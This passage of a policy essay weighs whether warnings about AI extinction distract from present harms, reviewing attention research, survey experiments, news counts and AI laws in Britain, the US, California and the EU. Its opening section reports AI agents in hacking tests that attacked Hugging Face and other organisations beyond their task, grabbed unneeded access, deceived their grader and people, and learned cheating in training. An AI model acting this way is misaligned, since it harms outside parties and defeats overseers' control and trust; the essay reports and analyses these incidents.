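OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as a "warning shot" and says today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. A good deal of evidence supports this reading. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they did so knowing it was outside their task. They cooperated on a large scale, acquired access they didn't immediately need and tried to deceive the system that judged them. The British agent also deceived people.

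The case for negligence draws on the same documents. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and the company restarted its tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as showing that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI also had software that monitors its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

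The other two organisations also made avoidable mistakes. Anthropic's test environments should have been isolated, but they allowed models onto the internet. Anthropic used an outside partner for the tests, but Mexico Business News quotes the company as "approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone". AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access, switched off the developers' safety filters and had nobody monitoring the runs live. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone because it hadn't thought this necessary.

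A publicity stunt to show off powerful products is unlikely, though the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected one. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, and AISI has no model to sell.

The two readings partly explain different things. Poor security explains why the agents reached real companies, but not why they tried to. If OpenAI had caught them a day earlier, it would still have had a model that would attack an outside company to pass a test. But OpenAI later found that, in the same kind of test, the model made more than 100 times fewer attempts to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. So a company's choices affect how often agents try as well as how far they get. This is encouraging, although a hundredfold reduction still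 leaves a problem if a company runs millions of agents.

Negligence and misalignment also overlap because a company can cause both. OpenAI unintentionally rewarded cheating during training. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. A critic who wants OpenAI held responsible can accept this and hold it responsible for the training too.

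### What the incidents do to the division between present and future harms

AI agents have already pursued unintended goals by means nobody had approved, the kind of behaviour that people worried about runaway AI had been predicting. This behaviour affected Hugging Face, Modal's customer, the three organisations that Claude entered and the maintainer whom an AI agent tried to manipulate. Each could, like Robert Williams in Detroit, point to an organisation that ran the software. These cases therefore don't fit the contrast that critics of the paperclip example have usually drawn between speculative machines and people whom AI has already hurt.

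The classification is already causing trouble. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts AI events into incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it might have. An AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the unauthorised access to a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. That treats the breaches as harm already done. Someone worried about runaway AI would also class the event as a hazard, because of what a more capable model might do in the same position.

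These cases add little support for the full paperclip scenario. They all arose in hacking tests, most of them with safeguards reduced or switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would do such things in an office. No agent seized power, and companies know how to repair the kind of harm that was done. Lowenstein Sandler's lawyers thought the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures didn't amount to an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

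The main remaining difference between these incidents and Bostrom's catastrophe is that people can still step in. AISI stopped its agents within about an hour of finding the problem. Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out on 13 July, but they continued inside OpenAI's network for another six days before a security alert revealed them.

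## Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Even if runaway AI is a real danger, warnings about it could draw away some of the attention that cases like Robert Williams's need. Critics usually assert that this happens and their opponents usually deny it, but neither side can settle the question by argument, because the effect of one worry on another varies by topic.

Talk of extinction may reduce concern about present harms if people's attention is limited, because time spent on extinction is then unavailable for other problems, such as deepfakes. Alarm about extinction may instead increase concern about present harms. Or the two worries may be independent, with people's opinion of police software depending only on what the police do with it. The effect could also differ between a reader, a newspaper and a charitable foundation, since a reader can worry about two things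 at once but a front page has room for only a few stories.

### Why attention might be a fixed sum

The idea that public attention is a fixed sum comes from research on how the news affects which problems people consider important. In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Zhu (1992) argued that a democracy produces far more issues than the public can handle, so a new issue usually gains attention at the expense of an old one. An American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the New York Times usually had seven or eight. Even when pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

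Zhu turned this into a formula. Applied to two worries about AI, it looks like this:

change in P = b × M × Q − c × N × P

P is the percentage of people who name present harms as the most important problem, and Q is the percentage who name extinction. M is the number of recent news stories about present harms, and N is the number about extinction. The first half of the formula counts the people who start naming present harms because of stories about them, and the second half counts those who stop because of stories about extinction. The constants b and c measure how strongly the stories affect people's answers.

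Suppose that P is 30, Q is 10, and newspapers run 20 stories about present harms and 40 about extinction in a week. In the fixed-sum case, with b and c both 0.001, concern about present harms gains 0.2 percentage points and loses 1.2, a net fall of one point. Stories about extinction would have no effect on concern about present harms if c were zero, and would increase it if c were negative.

Zhu tested the formula on the three issues that Americans named most often between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. The deficit and the war competed for public concern. News about the deficit drew people away from the war around the government shutdown of October 1990, while war news drew people away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as fighting approached. But news about either increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributes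 this to reporters, who often speculated about damage to the economy when they covered the deficit or the war.

Zhu concluded that competition is the general rule, with exceptions, because four of the six relationships he measured showed it. But two of those four were not statistically significant, which leaves two clear cases of competition and two of reinforcement. The three issues also accounted for only about 40 per cent of poll answers, and he used national totals, which can't show whether any individual changed their mind.

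Talk of extinction could draw attention to present harms or away from them. Both subjects concern AI, and the 2023 letter calling for a pause mentioned propaganda and lost jobs alongside the loss of control, much as war reporters mentioned the economy. But coverage that blames one party for an event can draw attention away from another. After the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, attention to the ferry's owner displaced attention to the government, and vice versa, both in the news and on Twitter. Critics fear something similar when a headline blames a rogue agent instead of the company that ran it.

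### Worry lasts longer than attention

Psychologists have a similar theory about emotion. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. The COVID-19 pandemic was a good opportunity to test this because it suddenly gave people almost everywhere a huge new worry.

In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people considered climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average rating fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent.

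Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people's attention to the pandemic rose, their attention to climate change fell, but their worry about it did not. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* interprets a fall in tweets about climate change as support for the theory of limited worry. But tweets are a better measure of attention than of worry, so its results fit those of Sisco and colleagues quite well.

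A severe crisis may make people more alert to other dangers. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) uses a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56 per cent were highly concerned about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44 per cent of those least affected by the war. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex and region. But they had no survey from before the war, and anxious people may have given higher answers to both questions.

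Other evidence supports the theory. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite studies in which the recession after 2008 seemed to reduce concern about climate change in Britain and the United States. They also describe a survey experiment in which Europeans were less willing to support climate policies after reading a message that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression than after one about climate alone. But people can become less willing to pay for solving a problem while still worrying about it.

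This makes the distraction claim harder to test with opinion polls. If AI follows the pattern of the pandemic, people could keep telling pollsters that they worry about deepfakes while reading and talking about them much less. The critics mostly complain that talk of extinction draws attention, money and lawmaking away from present harms, and a survey of worry could miss all of these effects.

### Three experiments with headlines

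*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test so far. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results later.

Each experiment had four groups. Three of them read five headlines each, with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another's were about its present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group, the control, read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

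In Study 1, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans about "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. The researchers then realised that this question mixed how probable a problem was with how serious it would be, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about the two separately. "Likelihood" was the chance of the problem occurring within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it did. In Study 3, in June, they put all three questions to 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

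The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with the group that read nothing.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
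| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a P below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would pass that test by luck even if all 69 effects were zero, so the adjusted figures allow for this.

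Six of the seven changes are increases, whereas the distraction claim predicts decreases. Only the increase in Study 1 is clearly significant after adjustment, and it suggests that worry about one AI risk increases worry about another.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. People who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less if they happened, perhaps because bias looks small beside the end of humanity. The adjusted P of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but that alone is not a good reason to dismiss the result.

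Study 3 is a better reason to doubt it. The change was +0.11, and the reported P implies a margin of error from roughly −0.18 to +0.40. That range excludes a fall as large as 0.42 but not a small one. Hoes and Gilardi would have needed about 17 times as many participants to detect a fall of 0.1 reliably. The two studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant in Study 2 rated only one present harm, while those in Study 3 rated several.

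The paper's title is therefore more definite than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. They also found that participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the paperclip maximiser has captured the public's attention. Oddly, participants rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as that of present harms, so the scale may not have captured the difference in size that much of this dispute depends on.

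### What headlines in an experiment can't test

Ratings of this kind don't make participants choose between risks, so they can give both extinction and deepfakes ten out of ten. But an editor who puts one on the front page may have to move the other inside. A foundation with a fixed budget and a committee with a fixed number of hearings face similar choices. Any of them could neglect present harms without worrying about them any less.

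Another limitation is that the control group read no headlines, so the experiments compared reading about extinction with reading nothing. Critics fear that stories about extinction replace other stories. Comparing people who read only about extinction with people who read only about present harms would test that concern more directly.

A single reading also can't reproduce the effect of months of coverage. Blake Richards and his co-authors suggested that people take cues from one another about what to notice. If so, a subject could slowly crowd out others as journalists follow their competitors and officials follow journalists. The experiments don't rule this out, but they don't provide evidence for it either.

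*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, reaches much the same conclusion. It says the Zurich experiments count against the simple idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but don't settle how such talk affects institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

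Other surveys offer some support for the idea that worrying about one AI risk can increase worry about others. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that people who fear that AI may become uncontrollable also tend to be more concerned about misinformation and weak regulation. This is only a correlation, and a general distrust of technology could explain it.

Describing AI in human terms seems to affect people's views less than some critics suppose, at least in the short run. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested whether such language changes people's views, including on who is responsible for harm. Any immediate effects were modest, whereas a text warning of AI's dangers changed people's perceptions substantially. Headlines about agents that have "gone rogue" may still shift blame over time, but a single exposure probably has little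 effect.

### What newspapers printed

If talk of extinction had crowded out other harms, it should have taken up a large share of the news. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, all reporting negative effects of AI. The articles appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the extinction warnings of 2023. An article could count in more than one category.

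| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles. Even if each had replaced an article about present harms, the direct loss would have been about 7 per cent of this coverage. The real loss was probably smaller, because some also discussed present harms and others may have replaced articles unrelated to AI.

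That counts against the strong form of the distraction claim, but the figure has several weaknesses. It gives a short item the same weight as a front-page investigation. It is an average over 34 months, so it could hide a few weeks in 2023 when extinction dominated coverage. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls. They also used GPT-4o to sort the articles' claims. In a check against 1,060 hand-sorted claims, it put about 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category, and errors on that scale could considerably change a figure as small as 7 per cent.

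Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1 per cent of articles against 6.8 per cent. In a companion study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same team found that right-leaning American outlets also covered discrimination and toxic content more often, in 36.1 per cent of articles against 24.9 per cent for left-leaning ones. If more coverage of one AI risk meant less coverage of another, one might have expected right-leaning outlets to write less about discrimination.

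However, right-leaning and left-leaning outlets often wrote about different victims. Right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets covered mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a facial-recognition match. So counting articles about "discrimination" doesn't measure how much attention cases like Robert Williams's received.

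The study found a similar difference in stories about AI safety and failures. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on machines that might annihilate humanity, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. If stories about extinction displace other coverage, they are likely to do so here, because an editor who wants one story about AI safety that week can choose either kind.

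Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 between 9 May and 20 June 2023. The second survey was under way when the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Support for government regulation of AI had risen in both parties, and a majority of Republicans now favoured it. ChatGPT had come out between the two surveys, so the rise can't be attributed to talk of extinction. But the officials evidently hadn't stopped thinking about more ordinary harms, since most expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and they supported policies on privacy, unemployment and fairness.

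All these data predate Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Extinction appeared in 7 per cent of articles about AI's harms up to 2024, but its share may have been far larger that month, and coverage on that scale could have different effects.

### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

In late 2023, when most people on both sides were still arguing from intuition, a man who worked in AI governance made an early attempt to measure distraction without using surveys. He disclosed that he was closer to the people worried about extinction than to those worried about present harms. He looked mainly at American policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and considered each weak evidence on its own.

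His search data began in January 2022 and covered 14 topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright and several well-known critics and their organisations. He assumed that general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in each of these topics, and that any other influences on them are unrelated to one another. These assumptions let him estimate how much searches about existential risk changed searches about these topics.

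He measured the changes in standard deviations, which reflect how much a topic's search figures normally vary. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in copyright fell by 0.3 (plausible range 0.10 to 0.44). Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organisation, rose by 0.3 (range 0.06 to 0.49). Searches for Emily Bender also rose, and those for "AI ethics" fell slightly. For the other ten topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

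Searches for copyright were 1.3 standard deviations higher after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months before, so the result for copyright doesn't mean that people lost interest in it. According to the model, searches would have risen even more without the warnings.

He admitted that the model was inaccurate because it surely left out other influences. For example, a televised Senate hearing on several dangers of AI would increase searches for both existential risk and algorithmic bias, and this would wrongly appear in the model as an effect of one on the other.

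Critics of the extinction warnings also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the warnings as before, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan saw sudden jumps. This is weaker evidence than it seems that present harms kept getting attention. Thousands of people may follow Bender after a journalist interviews her as a sceptic about extinction, but that interview is still about extinction rather than, say, a wrongful arrest.

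Grants are more convincing evidence, because an organisation can spend them on its own priorities. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. Its support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year between the same dates. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but didn't say over how many years.

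These grants show that foundations kept funding work on present harms in 2023. They don't show how much the foundations would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction, and they cover only a few organisations. Foundations can also take many months to approve a grant, so they may have started considering some of the August grants before the warnings. The analyst acknowledged this delay and claimed only that his evidence gave some reason to doubt that distraction had happened so far.

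He ended by questioning whether the distraction debate mattered much, since he thought, as Brennan does, that the real disagreement is about the risks themselves. This is right about people who put the chance of extinction near zero, since they would object to the warnings even if no other cause suffered. But someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent still has a reason to find out whether a particular way of warning people harms other causes, and to choose another if it does.

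### A study that could settle the matter

A good test needs a sudden burst of talk about extinction that present harms did not cause. Coxon's resignation is a candidate. Researchers could compare news outlets that covered it heavily with similar outlets that barely mentioned it.

Suppose that both groups of outlets published 100 stories a week about present harms in August. Afterwards, the outlets that ignored Coxon published 120 a week and those that covered him heavily published 110. The heavy coverage apparently displaced ten stories a week about present harms. If those outlets also ran 40 extra stories a week about extinction, each four extra stories displaced one about present harms. The researchers should also check which other subjects got less coverage, because the remaining 30 stories may have displaced football or foreign news.

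They would have to weigh stories by prominence as well as count them. They would also need a separate category for events such as the attack on Hugging Face, which was both a present harm and a warning about runaway AI. Since September brought several other big AI stories, they should repeat the comparison for earlier bursts of coverage, such as the one in spring 2023.

Testing whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms requires an experiment that lasts months. Volunteers could receive a weekly newsletter with five stories. In one group, a story about extinction would replace a football story, and in another it would replace a story about present harms. A third group would get no stories about extinction. At the end, everyone would make choices that involve giving something up, such as dividing a small sum between two charities or picking one question to send to their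 representative. If the group that lost the football story gave less to victims of deepfakes than the third group did, that would be real evidence that people have a fixed amount of concern. If it gave more, worry about extinction would be increasing worry about present harms.

The most useful records from foundations would be the applications they rejected. A foundation with a fixed budget for AI might fund research on superintelligence and reject an audit of welfare software in the same month, and its officers could say whether the two had competed. A donor who gives to AI work for the first time because of the extinction warnings diverts no money from the audit. Gary Marcus guesses that campaigners against extinction have received nearly a billion dollars, but we can't tell how much of that work on present harms lost without knowing where the money would otherwise have gone.

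Both camps should also say in advance how large a loss would change their minds. Losing one story about present harms for every 40 about extinction would confirm the weak claim, which hardly anybody disputes, while losing one for every two would strongly support *Nature*'s editors.

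## Have laws and institutions traded present harms for future ones?

Talk of extinction could change what governments do even if it doesn't affect the public's other worries. The table lists the main public measures since the warnings of 2023.

| Measure | Date | What it covers | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, as well as reports on the largest models | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
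| Bletchley summit | November 2023 | Mainly misuse and loss of control of advanced AI | No | Later summits changed the theme |
| California's deepfake laws | September 2024 | Sexual and election deepfakes | Yes | A judge struck down two election laws in 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | September 2024 | Catastrophes caused by the most expensive models | Would have been | Vetoed |
| Paris and New Delhi summits | February 2025 and February 2026 | Mainly investment, access to AI and its public benefits | No | Ended with voluntary statements |
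| Britain's AI Security Institute | Renamed February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime and loss of control | No | Still testing models in 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | May 2025 | Intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes | Yes | Platforms' duty to remove images began in May 2026 |
| EU duties for the largest models | August 2025 | Systemic risks, including loss of control | Yes | Commission could impose fines from August 2026; none by early December |
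| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control | Yes | Took effect in January 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | October 2025 | Companion chatbots and suicidal users | Yes | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Severe harm from the most advanced models | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Originally August 2026 | Hiring, credit, welfare and policing, among others | Yes | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
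| EU ban on AI-made intimate images | 2 December 2026 | Systems that make such images without consent | Yes | In force |

Governments have made binding rules on both present and future harms from AI, and have also vetoed, repealed or delayed rules of both kinds. A setback for rules on present harms supports the distraction claim only if concern about runaway AI caused it.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

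Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, sudden advances in ability and loss of control, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the people AI already affected.

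The two-day meeting is the clearest case of displacement in the table. It had room for only a few subjects, and the organisers chose to give most of the time to advanced AI. They said they did not mean to belittle misinformation, bias or automation, but thought existing international processes and national governments could deal with those better.

That division of labour makes sense only if somebody does the domestic work. In Britain, a policy paper of 29 March 2023 left AI to existing regulators without giving them new powers. The wish to attract investment explains this decision much better than fear of a superintelligence does. The paper's title described its approach as "pro-innovation", and officials must have written most of the text before the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause, only a week earlier. The statement on extinction came two months after the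 paper.

The later summits allow a rough test of whether concern about runaway AI kept present harms off the agenda. If it did, those harms should have received more attention once the concern faded. To some extent they did at the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries signed a final statement that discussed jobs, the environment and the concentration of market power, though the United States and Britain did not. President Macron, however, used the occasion to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

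India called its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and organised it around people, planet and progress. Like the Paris summit, it created no binding rules on discrimination or surveillance. Competition for investment had replaced much of the earlier focus on safety, so removing extinction from an agenda doesn't automatically shift attention to the people AI has already hurt.

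### The British institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute's first plans listed AI's effects on society as one of four areas for testing, alongside loss of control. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

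A public body with a limited budget said explicitly that it would set aside work on bias in favour of more serious dangers. This gives critics of the extinction warnings very clear evidence that priorities compete, without their having to infer it from newspaper counts or opinion polls.

It is much less clear that the government saw runaway AI as the graver danger. Fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms, and weapons and cyberattacks mostly involve people misusing AI. The change fits Timnit Gebru's complaint about national security better than it fits the usual distraction claim. Ministers also presented the new name as part of a plan for economic growth, when a new American administration was openly impatient with talk of safety. These circumstances don't prove a motive, but they explain the change at least as plausibly as fear of extinction does. The institute also continued to study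 loss of control.

British law as a whole does more about present harms than future ones. The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model for testing, but an applicant rejected by biased software can sue under the Equality Act 2010, and in 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent. Still, it is difficult to sue over software that nobody outside the company can inspect, and a public testing body could have helped with such cases.

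### Washington

President Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023, during the alarm about extinction. It used a Cold War law on defence production to make companies report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. It also told federal agencies to act on discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who had warned that month about hypothetical harms diverting attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Other people concerned with present harms criticised it for being hard to enforce, or for concentrating on how people use AI and neglecting how companies build it, but they did not generally complain that it ignored those harms.

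President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This removed the basis for both the reporting rules for the largest models and the work on discrimination. The change of government fully explains the loss of both. The order was vulnerable because a president can cancel a predecessor's order without asking Congress.

Between June and November 2023, members of Congress introduced bills on present harms, including workers' rights, privacy and election deepfakes. Bills are easy to introduce, so these are weak evidence of commitment. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 is better evidence. It makes publishing intimate images without consent a federal crime, whether they are real or AI-made, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Congress had still passed no comparable law on loss of control,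 so the binding federal protection was against a present harm.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules would hold back American companies. The order criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name, but its argument applied equally to state laws on catastrophic risk.

### California

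California is the best place to look for a direct trade, because its legislature considered bills on present and future harms in the same weeks. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes, some about sexual images and others about elections. He then vetoed SB 1047, which was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut these models down completely and to guard against mass casualties and very expensive damage.

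Swoboda and colleagues cite Newsom's decisions as evidence against the distraction claim, because he should have made the opposite ones if politicians were neglecting present harms for the sake of runaway AI. They report that he feared SB 1047 would burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation in a competitive global market. He also objected that the bill focused on the largest models and so overlooked smaller, specialised systems that might be equally or more disruptive.

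That last objection resembles the critics' argument, but it probably wasn't decisive. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the most advanced models but places a much lighter burden on companies. This suggests that the burden had mattered more than the focus. Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, but they don't have to provide an off switch.

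Two weeks after SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. On the same day he vetoed a bill that would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline or dismiss workers, objecting that it was too broad and would burden businesses that used innocuous tools. These objections to a law on present harms were much like those he had raised against SB 1047. In September 2026, California passed laws on AI auditing and on firing decisions.

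A federal judge also removed some protection in August 2025 by striking down two of the 2024 laws on election deepfakes. The judge ruled that one conflicted with federal protection for online platforms and that the other violated freedom of speech. Both objections were unrelated to concerns about runaway AI.

Other states have passed laws on both subjects. New York's RAISE Act imposes duties much like those of SB 53, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. New York City has required annual bias audits of some hiring software since 2023, but a state audit published in December 2025 found that the city did little to enforce the requirement. Counting statutes, as both camps do, can therefore exaggerate how well people are protected.

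### Europe's two timetables

The critics' fear comes closest to being accurate in the EU. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets separate duties for the makers of the largest general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire or who gets welfare benefits. The duties for model makers began to apply in August 2025. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.

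The main high-risk duties were due to start that same day, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus had come into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties were delayed by 16 months, to December 2027, for uses such as hiring and welfare, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Uuk (2026) confirms in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the duty on public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights will also apply only from December 2027.

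The practical loss may last longer than 16 months, because the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps a grace period for systems already on the market. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Applicants would still have older laws on discrimination and data protection, but not the checks the AI Act was supposed to add.

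The regulation gives three reasons for the delay: the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, many countries had not set up their regulators, and going ahead regardless would have raised costs. Legislators seldom admit in a law that they gave way to lobbying, so the official reasons need checking. The reason about regulators is accurate. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing a Politico report, says that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had none in December 2026, 15 months after the deadline, and that appointments in 11 other countries were temporary.

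Business pressure also mattered. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the rules for the largest models. They got most of what they wanted on the high-risk duties and nothing on the largest models. Concern about advanced AI may have helped protect the rules for the largest models. That would explain part of the difference between the two timetables, but it wouldn't mean that this concern delayed the high-risk duties. Private standards bodies were writing the late standards, and national governments were responsible for the missing regulators. The Commission staff who supervise large models were responsible for neither.

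The bans in the original act also suggest that the EU has not simply neglected present harms. Since February 2025 it has prohibited practices such as social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. Those rules took effect six months before the duties for the largest models.

### Which risks a model's maker must study

On paper, the act's rules for the largest models require companies to consider both runaway AI and present harms. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, a passage from the act's introduction, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves, along with harmful bias, discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy.

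In practice they do not rank equally. Most leading developers follow a voluntary code of practice that helps them show they comply with the act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies using the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, but discrimination isn't among the four. The first draft of the code, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in its main list.

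This is a stronger example of displacement than the postponed deadlines, because the drafters directly ranked loss of control above discrimination. A defender can answer that discrimination depends mostly on how people use a model. A bank's loan software can be unfair even if the underlying model passed every test, so the high-risk duties are a better way to address discrimination. That answer was reasonable until the EU postponed those duties. For at least 16 months, the drafters' rules leave discrimination mostly to duties that don't yet apply.

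The drafters could have kept both discrimination and loss of control, because a list of five risks would have been workable. But each compulsory risk costs developers money to test, and companies had pressed for a shorter list. Fear of runaway AI therefore helps explain why the drafters kept loss of control, but they more likely dropped discrimination to limit costs.

The Omnibus did one small thing for people worried about bias by allowing more companies to process sensitive data, such as records of ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct discrimination. But the regulation states that this permission does not oblige companies to look for discrimination.

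### A ban on intimate deepfakes

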